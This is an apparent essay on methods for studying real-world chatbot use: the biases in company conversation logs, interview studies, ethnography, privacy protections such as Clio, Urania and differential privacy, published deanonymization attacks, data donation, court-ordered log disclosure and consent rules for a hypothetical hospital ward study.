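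Company research can still be useful. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that whoever runs a system often has the best data and an interest in the result. Waymo, for example, could compare its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers because it knew how far its cars had driven. Companies sometimes publish uncomfortable figures, as OpenAI did with its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent.

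Reuel and Shayne Longpre, a recent doctoral graduate of the MIT Media Lab, led the AI Observatory to provide an independent source of conversation data. It combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. According to Guo, these contain 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, recorded from 2023 to 2025. That averages about five conversations per person and 470 per model, which is enough data to show that one company's users aren't typical of all users, but too little to check most of the companies' detailed figures.

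The Rutgers panel is much larger and more recent, though it covers only ChatGPT and only Americans who volunteered. Other public collections have their own biases. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from links that users had made public, and people are unlikely to publish conversations about private matters such as debt. Companies aren't the only ones that filter their data, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed sexual and adversarial conversations from WildChat before sampling 100,000. Microsoft's data in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) exclude anyone with fewer than five conversations, including people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

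| Source | Sample | Period | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* | About 2.8 million Claude conversations | Nov–Dec 2024 | Conversations flagged as harmful |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations | May 2024–June 2025 | Business accounts, minors |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.7 million Gemini interactions | April 2026 | Paid API use, several other Google products |
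| *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* | 686,722 Copilot conversations | 2024 | Light users |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations | July 2025–June 2026 | People who didn't volunteer |
| AI Observatory | 24,521 conversations with 52 models | 2023–2025 | Recent models |

### Why the figures differ

Coding made up 36% of Anthropic's sample in September 2025, but only 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in the latest OpenAI data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Claude attracts more programmers, and OpenAI's figure excludes Codex, its separate coding tool, so neither number is a good estimate of how much people use AI for coding in general.

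The gap is just as wide for automation, which is a more consequential question. Google found that attempts to automate a task from start to finish made up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work, while Anthropic's share for complete tasks was 39%. The two companies have different users and define automation differently, and Google describes its method for classifying intent as an early attempt. A politician could use these figures to argue either that AI is replacing office workers or that it isn't.

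Work appears to make up a smaller share of AI use in company logs than in surveys, partly because the two count different things. More than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans had nothing to do with work by mid-2025, and for Google's conversational products the figure was 86%. But in Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), half of employed Americans who had used AI in the past week said they used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The companies counted messages or conversations, while Epoch counted people. If one employee sends ten work messages and ten personal ones, and another sends 60 personal ones, half of these employees use AI at least as much for work, but only 12.5% of their messages are about work. Epoch also asked only people with jobs, and its figure includes tools that employers pay for.

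The same logs can produce very different estimates. Rutgers University found that 10.2% of its conversations were mainly about health, but that 22% were about health when it ran a classifier on every conversation and included emotional support. Emotional support made up a fifth of the larger group, so removing it would still leave nearly 18%. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from conversations in which health came up but wasn't the main subject. Quoting either figure without its definition could mislead readers by a factor of two.

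### A question at twenty to six

Even with better definitions, conversation logs would lack whatever users don't type. In an invented example, a care assistant in a nursing home messages a free chatbot on her phone at 5.40 in the morning to ask whether a woman of 84 with a headache can take ibuprofen. She mentions that the woman is on warfarin, a blood thinner. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen would raise the risk of bleeding, that paracetamol is usually safer, and that a headache after a fall needs emergency care. The care assistant sends no further message.

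| | Conversation log | Observer in the nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Why she asked | Only the question itself | She had been on hold to the out-of-hours doctor for half an hour |
| Who else was there | No record | A colleague who knew that the woman had slipped in the bathroom that evening |
| Whether she used the answer | No further message | She read the first line and fetched paracetamol, then read the rest when her colleague mentioned the slip, and called an ambulance |
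| Exact wording | Complete | Perhaps a glimpse of the screen |
| Other people with the same question | Everyone who asked that chatbot | Nobody else that night |

The log would be identical if the colleague had been on her break and nobody had called an ambulance. A developer reading the log might reasonably mark the reply as correct and move on. The observer could suggest putting the question about a fall first, where a tired person will see it.

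An automated classifier might also put the conversation in the wrong category. The care assistant never mentioned that she was at work, so the classifier could easily count her as a relative looking after her mother. The same uncertainty about who the users are affects the early-morning peak in the Rutgers data, which could include night-shift workers, parents of sick children and people kept awake by pain, all with quite different needs.

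The example favours the observer because something happened that night, whereas on most nights an observer would only watch people sleep. The last row shows the log's advantage, since a company that found thousands of similar questions would know the problem was worth fixing.

Studies of real conversation logs also have difficulty showing what users do next. Rutgers researchers found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations with ChatGPT and brought in an outside source in only 0.36%. Perhaps hardly anyone checks what ChatGPT says about politics, or perhaps people check by opening another browser tab or asking a spouse, which leaves no trace in the conversation. The figures are good evidence that people rarely challenge the chatbot within the conversation, but much weaker evidence that they believe it.

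*Assessing Large Language Models*, an early post by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, argued that context would be hard to infer even with access to every company's servers. It also noted that people can run models on their own computers without sending data to any company.

Researchers can recover some context by asking users directly. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people shared their ChatGPT histories, an average of 461 conversations each, and answered a survey about why they used it. WildChat, by contrast, averages 1.8 conversations per user, so it can't show how one person's habits develop. But a survey months later wouldn't help much in the care assistant's case, because the assistant might not remember that night or want to admit what nearly happened.

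### Interviews by the tens of thousands

Anthropic similarly says that its earlier research on its own logs showed a great deal about what people used Claude for, but far less about how Claude affected them or how they felt about AI. It therefore built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people using a guide that researchers prepare with its help.

Anthropic (2025) first tried this on 1,250 professionals. They included 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, and each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes, according to The Decoder. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude account to take part, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did.

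Interviews on this scale can pick up views that a small sample would miss. Cresswell's team could easily have missed something that only one person in 50 would mention, but among 80,508 people about 1,600 would mention it. Interviews can also bring out feelings that don't appear in a log. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?", but the lawyer's log might contain only contracts.

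But everyone in the larger study already used Claude and was willing to discuss AI with a chatbot from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. When Anthropic surveyed Americans in general, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust Anthropic were probably less likely to accept its invitation. The chatbot also can't observe people at work.

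People's accounts sometimes don't match the logs. In the study of professionals, workers described 65% of their AI use as augmentation, or working together with the model, and 35% as automation. Claude's logs suggested 47% augmentation and 49% automation, according to AIGazine. It concludes that people don't always realise how much they rely on AI to complete whole tasks.

That may be right, since METR's programmers misjudged their own speed just as badly. But the interviewees and the people in the logs may have been different people. Also, if a worker asks Claude for a complete letter and then spends 20 minutes rewriting it in a word processor, the log accurately records a fully delegated task and the worker accurately remembers a joint effort. Someone could find out how often this happens by watching a dozen such workers for a week, but not by collecting more logs or interviews.

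### Thick description by machine

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) think language models could do part of the ethnographer's job. Their paper, *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, starts from Geertz's distinction between thick and thin description. Large organisations have had to rely on thin descriptions, usually numbers, because they can handle these for millions of people. A hospital tracks length of stay and readmissions, although health also depends on what a patient needs to be able to do to live a meaningful life. Anthropologists and literary critics know how to describe what the numbers miss, but no hospital system can employ enough of them. Kommers and colleagues argue that this bottleneck is disappearing because language models can now write and process thick descriptions at least partly automatically.

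They do not claim that the models understand the text they generate. They also name five challenges, including preserving context, allowing for several interpretations, and combining the views of people who live in a culture with those of people who study it from a distance.

The argument is convincing where the context is already in words. If Anthropic's 80,508 interviews were as long as those in the first study, listening to them would take 13,000 to 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. A model can read them all, count how many people worry about skills, and pick out the lawyer who worries about reading.

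It is much less convincing for logs of brief requests. Kommers and colleagues give the example of a music service that records every click but not whether a listener is working or has friends round. A language model couldn't infer this from the clicks either. It could write a vivid paragraph about a dinner party, but that would be fiction, which a manager might mistake for evidence. Given the care assistant's question, a model might similarly produce a moving account of a daughter worrying about her mother. In Geertz's example, someone who had seen only the eyelid move couldn't tell a wink from a twitch, however well they described it.

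The large log studies currently use language models to reduce the detail in their descriptions. Google's software summarises each conversation and discards the full text, then summarises groups of summaries, keeping only the details needed to assign a category. This protects users and makes counting possible, but it removes most of what a thick description would need.

A fair test of Kommers and colleagues' proposal would compare the two methods at one site. An ethnographer could spend a month on a ward while a language model wrote an account from the same month's logs, and the nurses could then mark the mistakes and omissions in both. The model would probably describe what nurses ask well but explain why they ask it badly. If it did both well, there would be much less reason to pay for fieldwork.

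### People who leave no log

Conversation logs contain nothing about people who have never tried AI. About half of American adults didn't use chatbots in February 2026, according to the Pew survey described in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). But the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

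For *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots and surveyed 230 people, 136 of whom were non-adopters. Many of the interviewees weren't opposed to AI. One had been waiting for her younger sister to teach her to use ChatGPT, but they had never got round to it. Another wanted help scheduling group meetings for children from two school grades, a task she called "a huge nightmare".

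In the survey, non-adopters were more than four times as likely as regular users to include physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to include caring for others. Regular users gave more weight to writing, reading and creative work. Zhou and colleagues worry that developers who learn from logs will keep improving chatbots for the people who already like them.

Their evidence is suggestive but limited. They recruited the survey participants through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, so the non-adopters among them may be unusually comfortable with computers. What matters most to people may also differ from what they would ask a chatbot. Google's later data also complicate their findings, because existing users already ask a lot about running a household, making purchases and fixing appliances.

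ChatGPT's users may be moving in the same direction. Writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21% in the latest figures, and practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. The shift may come from new kinds of users with different needs, as Zhou and colleagues would expect. But existing users may also have changed their habits, or moved their writing to employer-paid accounts, which OpenAI excludes from these figures.

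An observer on a ward can see the nurse who never opens the chatbot and ask whether she distrusts it, has no time to learn it, or can write faster without it. Deployment ethnography can therefore include non-users who work alongside users. Researchers would still miss the woman waiting for her sister's lesson unless they also visited places where nobody uses AI yet.

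## Studying conversation records without exposing users

On 4 August 2006, researchers at the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches that more than 650,000 people had made over three months, to help other researchers. They had replaced each username with a number, but all of a person's searches carried the same number, so readers could link them. Within days, New York Times reporters had traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had looked up landscapers in her town and several people with her surname. AOL soon took the file down, but others had already copied it.

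### Why removing names is not enough

Facts that don't identify a person on their own can do so when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that gender, date of birth and postcode are enough to single out 87% of Americans. People tell chatbots far more than that. The public WildChat collection lists only a scrambled internet address and an estimated region for each user, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that some users typed personal information into their conversations.

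Language models have made it much easier to match such details to a person. In December 2025 Anthropic published its 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifying information. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and in some cases to a single interviewee. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six confirmed matches, which may be the same six. Nobody has published the correct answers, so a person has to judge each match. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which tested the same interviews, acknowledges that the true success rate is uncertain.

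The scientists had described their work in so much detail that very few published projects matched their descriptions. Anyone who wants thick description faces this problem, because the details that make an account informative also narrow down who it could be about.

### What users expect

Removing names also doesn't change who can read the text. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people who care about privacy mostly want information to flow the way they expect in a given setting, which she calls contextual integrity. To judge a flow, she considers who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her depression, but not to tell her employer.

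*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) applies this idea to ChatGPT histories, which people write in private and researchers may read later. By Nissenbaum's standard, AOL wronged even the users nobody identified, because people don't expect strangers to read their searches.

Nissenbaum's standard is harder to apply to chatbots because people don't yet know what to expect. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women about using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information. All were unsure what the companies did with their data, and 15 thought a company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. If users come to expect the worst, a company can meet their expectations while protecting very little. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a new flow of information serves the purpose of the setting. Sharing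 conversations for a study that makes a chatbot's medical advice safer would pass that test more easily than selling them to advertisers.

### Clio, step by step

To show how Anthropic's tool Clio works, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, give an example from WildChat, in which a user wanted a social media caption for a video about why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio processes such a conversation in six steps:

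1. A small Claude model extracts features by answering set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. In this case it wrote that the user wanted a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.
2. Other software turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and uses these to sort the conversations into groups.
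3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. The caption request went into a group about social media captions "for diverse topics".
5. Another model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes the ones that fail.
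6. Clio sorts the groups into broader ones. At the top level, the caption request came under digital marketing for businesses.

The minimum group size is similar to *k*-anonymity, an older rule that requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others. This hides which record belongs to which person, but not what everyone in the group has in common. If 60 workers at one factory ask about symptoms of lead poisoning, a description of the group could reveal something about all of them.

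Tamkin and colleagues tested the protections on 5,000 Claude conversations. They used a model to rate the privacy of each text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (no identifying details). A score of 3, which they considered acceptable, meant the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries. Almost all the group descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

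These are good results from a fairly small test. If the groups averaged 50 conversations, there were only about 100 descriptions, and finding no failures among them is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. The rating model was 98% accurate on 1,237 examples, but the researchers made the bad examples by inserting invented private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into harmless descriptions. The model might find less obvious clues harder to catch.

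Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. For these searches, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts producing spam this way. Users' privacy therefore depends on Anthropic's rules for its staff as well as on the software.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

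*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could learn a particular person's illness from Clio's descriptions. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus invented medical ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations designed to reveal the illness.

A model guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone named the right illness for 22% of targets. With the descriptions, the attacker got 39% right when Claude models ran the copy and 81% when Qwen models did. When the attacker answered only if sure, it answered for 17% to 65% of targets, depending on the models, and was almost always correct.

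The final privacy check didn't help. When the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 descriptions gave away the target's illness, and the checking model flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top score, partly because it treated age and gender as common information. A stranger couldn't identify a 47-year-old man with a cough and lung cancer, but a colleague who already knew about the cough might. A similar checker probably did so well in Anthropic's own test because the giveaways there were more obvious.

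Larger samples made the attack much harder. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker could confidently extract the illness of only 2% of targets, even when the attacker knew five of the target's symptoms. In a real study, the random sample would also usually miss the target's conversation. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because it announces a study's sampling dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may learn about a study's design earlier, and that people who misuse AI services already run large numbers of automated accounts.

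Anthropic is probably right that few people would go to this trouble to learn about a neighbour's illness, but someone might do it to learn about a politician. A company that calls its summaries private should be able to say how much they protect that politician.

OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use gives an attacker less information to exploit. It sorts conversations under fixed labels, so no model writes a free-text description that might contain a secret, and it publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker could still exploit rare combinations of labels, but they haven't tested this. Fixed labels also limit research because they can't reveal a use of ChatGPT that nobody thought to label.

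### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. Let $D$ be a collection of records, and let $D'$ be the same collection with one person's data added or removed. A method $M$ that includes some randomness is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

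$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Apart from a small allowance $\delta$, no result can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with your data as without it, or the other way round. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the factor is about 2.7. If your neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that your data includes a question about bankruptcy, the presence of your data can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%, even if the neighbour knows everything about the other users.

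Suppose a company wants to publish how many users asked in one month whether someone on warfarin could take ibuprofen. Each user adds at most one to the count, so the company can achieve differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon = 1$. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4, which is about 12% of a count of 12 but only about 0.1% of a count of 1,200.

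A count of 12 is still useful with this much noise, since the published figure will be within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time. If researchers publish 20 counts and one user could appear in all of them, dividing the total $\varepsilon$ equally gives each count an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 28. The count of 1,200 is still accurate to within a few per cent, but the count of 12 can no longer be distinguished from the noise.

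Differential privacy requires published results to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person used the chatbot. It therefore obscures rare cases most, and these are often what an ethnographer wants to study. A detailed account of one person can't meet the requirement at all.

### Google's Urania

Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give such a guarantee for written descriptions. Researchers at Google found a way, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it calculates the centre and size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model is given only the most common keywords and writes the description from them, so nobody can trick it into repeating a conversation.

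The protection removed a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues compared the topics Urania found at several privacy settings with those found by a simplified version of Clio. The table gives the total $\varepsilon$ for each setting.

| Total $\varepsilon$ | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of these privacy settings to about 300 at the strongest. Some of the remaining descriptions were also poor. One user's question about whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up in a group called "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model used as a judge still picked Urania's descriptions over the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, but it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 on a separate five-point scale. Liu and colleagues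 suspect that people would be more sensitive to the missing detail than the model was.

Their evidence that Urania leaks less in practice is weak, because the difference they measured is small enough that it could easily be chance. They ran both systems 200 times on small sets of invented conversations. Half the sets included one sensitive medical conversation, and they tried to identify those sets from the systems' descriptions. Given one set with the medical conversation and one without, their test would pick the right one 53% of the time for Urania and 58% for the simplified Clio, compared with 50% for guessing.

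The attack by Annamalai and colleagues was a harder test. Against Urania with $\varepsilon = 25$, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. With $\varepsilon = 50$ and Qwen models, all of them were correct. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both the Urania paper and the attack paper, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. The researchers did not look at any of the images or read individual prompts. They report a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the table, but still obtained roughly 800 groups. Some were quite specific, such as "Crying with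 Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", and others covered organic chemistry diagrams and furniture placement. Users mentioned Rembrandt more often than any other artist.

Random sampling probably accounts for much of this improvement. A conversation that is unlikely to be in the sample can't affect the result much on average. If an analysis has privacy level $\varepsilon$ and each conversation has probability $q$ of being in the sample, the level for the whole collection is

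$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right).$$

An analysis with $\varepsilon = 5$ on a random sample of one in every 5,000 conversations has an $\varepsilon'$ of about 0.03, provided nobody can find out which conversations were sampled. Companies with billions of conversations can sample at this rate and still have enough to study, but a hospital with a few thousand can't.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, and most people have many. For someone with 25 conversations in the collection, the limit rises from 0.04 to 25 × 0.04 = 1, which is still reasonable protection but weaker than the original figure suggests.

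Tucker-Ray and colleagues wanted to compare how long and complex people's prompts were in different categories, but the noise kept them from doing so precisely. *SHIP* (2026) describes another system with a formal guarantee, which can lose detail within a conversation. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the system recovered all three topics of one invented conversation in the right order, but from a conversation with five topics it released only "programming". An ethnographer might care most about how someone got from one topic to the next.

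### Asking users for their records

Researchers who need the actual text of conversations can ask users to donate it. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and the donors for *Bowling with ChatGPT* used that right to get their chat histories from OpenAI. The researchers could therefore choose their own questions and didn't need the company's approval for the study.

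The system described in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) also lets donors choose which platforms, kinds of data and dates to share before an encrypted transfer. It records these choices, so a researcher who finds nothing from March can tell whether the donor withheld that month or the data are missing for another reason.

Filtering on the user's own device gives donors more control. For *Behavior Latticing* (2026), participants recorded their screens while software tried to infer their motivations. They could pause the recording at any time and delete screenshots before processing. University-run models processed the screenshots, but these stayed on the participants' devices. Researchers learnt only what participants chose to read aloud or show them in interviews, apart from the data that three participants donated for further analysis.

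Such a small group of donors can't represent users in general, and larger donation studies have a milder version of the same problem. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 established ChatGPT users (27%) completed a study and donated their histories. Researchers invited those donors to a follow-up, and 425 took part. People with embarrassing histories were probably among the first to drop out, and those who stayed may have deleted their most informative conversations.

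Donated conversation histories can still identify people after researchers have removed names. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 donors from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria gave an average of 162 conversations each. The researchers replaced identifying details with general labels such as "person" and "location", but a long history may still reveal someone's job, illnesses and family. It also contains information about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to donate.

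Researchers can reduce the risk by destroying the link between donors and their files, but then they can't find a donor's file if that person later wants it deleted. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* took this approach and warned donors of the problem beforehand. Without the link, researchers also can't ask donors what they meant by a message, which an ethnographer would often want to do.

### Letting researchers ask questions without reading the answers

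A company can also let outsiders study its logs without giving them the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each team wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

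The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude. This is an improvement on companies choosing all the questions themselves. But Anthropic still chose the partners, all of whom it already knew, and its staff read every group description before passing it on. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, as well as one whole question from the Oxford study that they thought had produced misleading results.

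Bad questions are hard to spot when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic gives an invented example in which researchers ask Claude what each user thinks about running. Claude might answer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a sedentary hobby. If researchers ask what went wrong in every conversation, Claude will report a fault even in a good one. The partners tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude, which are quite different.

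Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the results. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, they identified no users, though they linked one group to a popular open-source program. This is encouraging evidence about these results, but it doesn't answer the objection from Annamalai and colleagues, because the Imperial team worked from finished descriptions and couldn't plant conversations beforehand.

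Exact totals can reveal small groups that a company meant to hide. If it reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, readers can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation. Differential privacy would add noise to all three totals, so readers couldn't be sure that the high-frustration conversation existed.

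### Twenty million conversations in court

None of these methods protects the conversations that a company already stores. The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for allegedly training ChatGPT on their work without permission. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million conversation logs as evidence, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

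OpenAI later resisted handing over even those. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that they were relevant and ordered OpenAI to produce them (The Decoder, *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*). A district judge ruled the same way in January 2026 (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing books and news articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

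The 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes OpenAI's business and education customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). Someone who asked ChatGPT about a divorce in December 2022, soon after its release, could hardly have expected a newspaper's lawyers to obtain the conversation. By Nissenbaum's standard, that is a serious change of recipient, even without a name attached. But the plaintiffs also have a good argument for access, since the logs may show whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

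Deleting a conversation didn't always erase it. The Decoder reports that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, after plaintiffs accused the company of destroying evidence. Most of the women interviewed about reproductive health had suspected that deleted conversations were kept, which was true of ChatGPT while the order was in force.

The surest way to protect users is not to keep the records. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it. Researchers often want records kept longer, because they can't study how someone's habits change over three years if the company deletes everything after a month. Companies could publish protected totals every month and then delete the text, but researchers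 could never go back to those conversations with a new question.

### What would be left of one question

The choice of method depends on how much of a conversation researchers need. In the invented nursing-home example, the methods would keep very different amounts of the care assistant's question about ibuprofen.

| Method | Who might still learn something private | What would remain of her question |
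|---|---|---|
| Publishing text without names | Anyone who can match the details | All her words |
| OpenAI's fixed labels | Company staff, perhaps an attacker | One more request for health advice |
| Clio | Company staff, perhaps an attacker | Perhaps a group about drug interactions |
| Urania | Company staff | A broad health topic, if her group survives |
| Data donation | The research team and anyone who obtains its files | Whatever she agrees to share |
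| Restricted access | Company staff, perhaps an attacker | Part of a total or a group description |

Urania would be a good choice for finding out whether thousands of people ask about blood thinners at night, and it gives the clearest privacy guarantee. Clio would probably be better for discovering that night staff in care homes ask such questions at all, but it carries a small, poorly measured risk of exposing users.

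Only donation gives researchers a way to learn what happened after the care assistant put down her phone, because they can ask her if they have kept in touch. But she would have to decide whether to tell them about the resident, who never agreed to take part.

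## Running a field study with consent and feeding it into tests

The care assistant's story includes a resident who never agreed to take part, and an observer on a hospital ward regularly encounters people in the same position. Suppose a hospital has given its nurses an AI assistant that drafts discharge notes, and it invites a researcher to spend six weeks on two wards studying how they use the drafts. Nobody has tested the exact protocol in this hypothetical example, but many of its rules resemble ones that real studies have used.

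### Choosing the wards and getting approval

The observer should ask how many drafts each ward produces in a month, then choose one ward that uses the assistant heavily and one that hardly uses it, because managers will probably suggest the ward where it works best. Here he picks a surgical ward with many short stays and a ward for older patients, where several nurses still write their own notes. Two wards can't show how common a habit is across the hospital, but including the second lets him ask people why they avoid the tool. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a plan for evaluating AI where people use it, similarly recommends recruiting extra non-users and giving their answers more weight.

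An independent ethics committee should review the plan before the observer approaches anyone. Full review is the safer choice, although the hospital may be tempted to call the study quality improvement, which usually needs less review. The observer intends to publish, and a careless sentence could get a nurse fired. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires approval even for fairly mild tests. According to its *ARIA Design Document*, NIST's research protections office must approve any AI test with users before staff enrol people.

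The committee also has to consider the law on confidential conversations. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes software that learns by watching professionals at work. It says that the lawful basis for the observation and the rights of everyone observed must be settled before the observation starts. A human observer should meet the same conditions.

### Asking again every shift

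Each nurse gets a leaflet a week before the first visit and signs a consent form with the observer. He asks again at the start of every shift, because a nurse who agreed in week one may not want to be watched in week five if she is looking after a dying patient or has slept badly. Anyone can say "not today" without giving a reason, or tell him to close his notebook halfway through a conversation. The observer on the Swedish ward asked for permission in much the same way.

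Nurses can withdraw completely until four weeks after the last visit, and the observer will delete his notes about any nurse who does. After that date, he will have merged the nurses' actions into themes and test cases, and he can't remove one nurse's actions without discarding other people's material. The consent form should give the exact date.

Even a few refusals leave large gaps. If 90% of staff agree to take part and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four people in a conversation have agreed is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The observer has to leave the other third of such conversations, or write down only what the consenting participants said and did. They should record how often this happened, because the missing conversations may well be the tense ones.

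### Patients, visitors and passing doctors

The study is about nurses, but patients are in the room and their details are on the screen. Posters at the ward entrance explain who the observer is and when he will be there. Before the observer goes to a bedside, the nurse asks the patient whether he may come, and then the observer asks too.

The observer stays away from patients who are too confused or sedated to decide whether to take part. This rule is easy to defend, but on the ward for older patients it leaves out people who can't follow their own discharge instructions, and a bad note may harm them most. The committee could let a relative advise on the patient's behalf. For a first study of a drafting tool, it would be reasonable to accept this gap and report it in the published study.

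The screen is harder to deal with, because a discharge draft is almost entirely personal information. If the patient has agreed, the observer can read it. Otherwise he looks away and the nurse tells him what she changed, such as the clinic if the draft named the wrong one.

The observer can't ask for consent beforehand from people who join unexpectedly, like a doctor from another department or a patient's daughter who phones. He introduces himself at the first pause, and until they agree, he writes only what concerns the assistant, such as "a doctor asked for a shorter note", without describing the doctor.

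### Nurses who fear their manager

A nurse can't easily refuse a researcher whom her manager has invited, so the manager should never handle the consent forms or learn who declined. Anyone on the ward can see whom the observer follows, so the observer should also spend time sitting near the nurses who refused, and write nothing about them.

Some nurses may be using a free chatbot on their own phones, against hospital rules. This could be the observer's most valuable finding, and also the one that puts nurses at most risk. The workers in *Configuration Work* kept quiet about this kind of use. Before the first visit, the hospital should promise in writing that managers won't see the field notes or use the study to discipline anyone. A staff representative should keep a copy.

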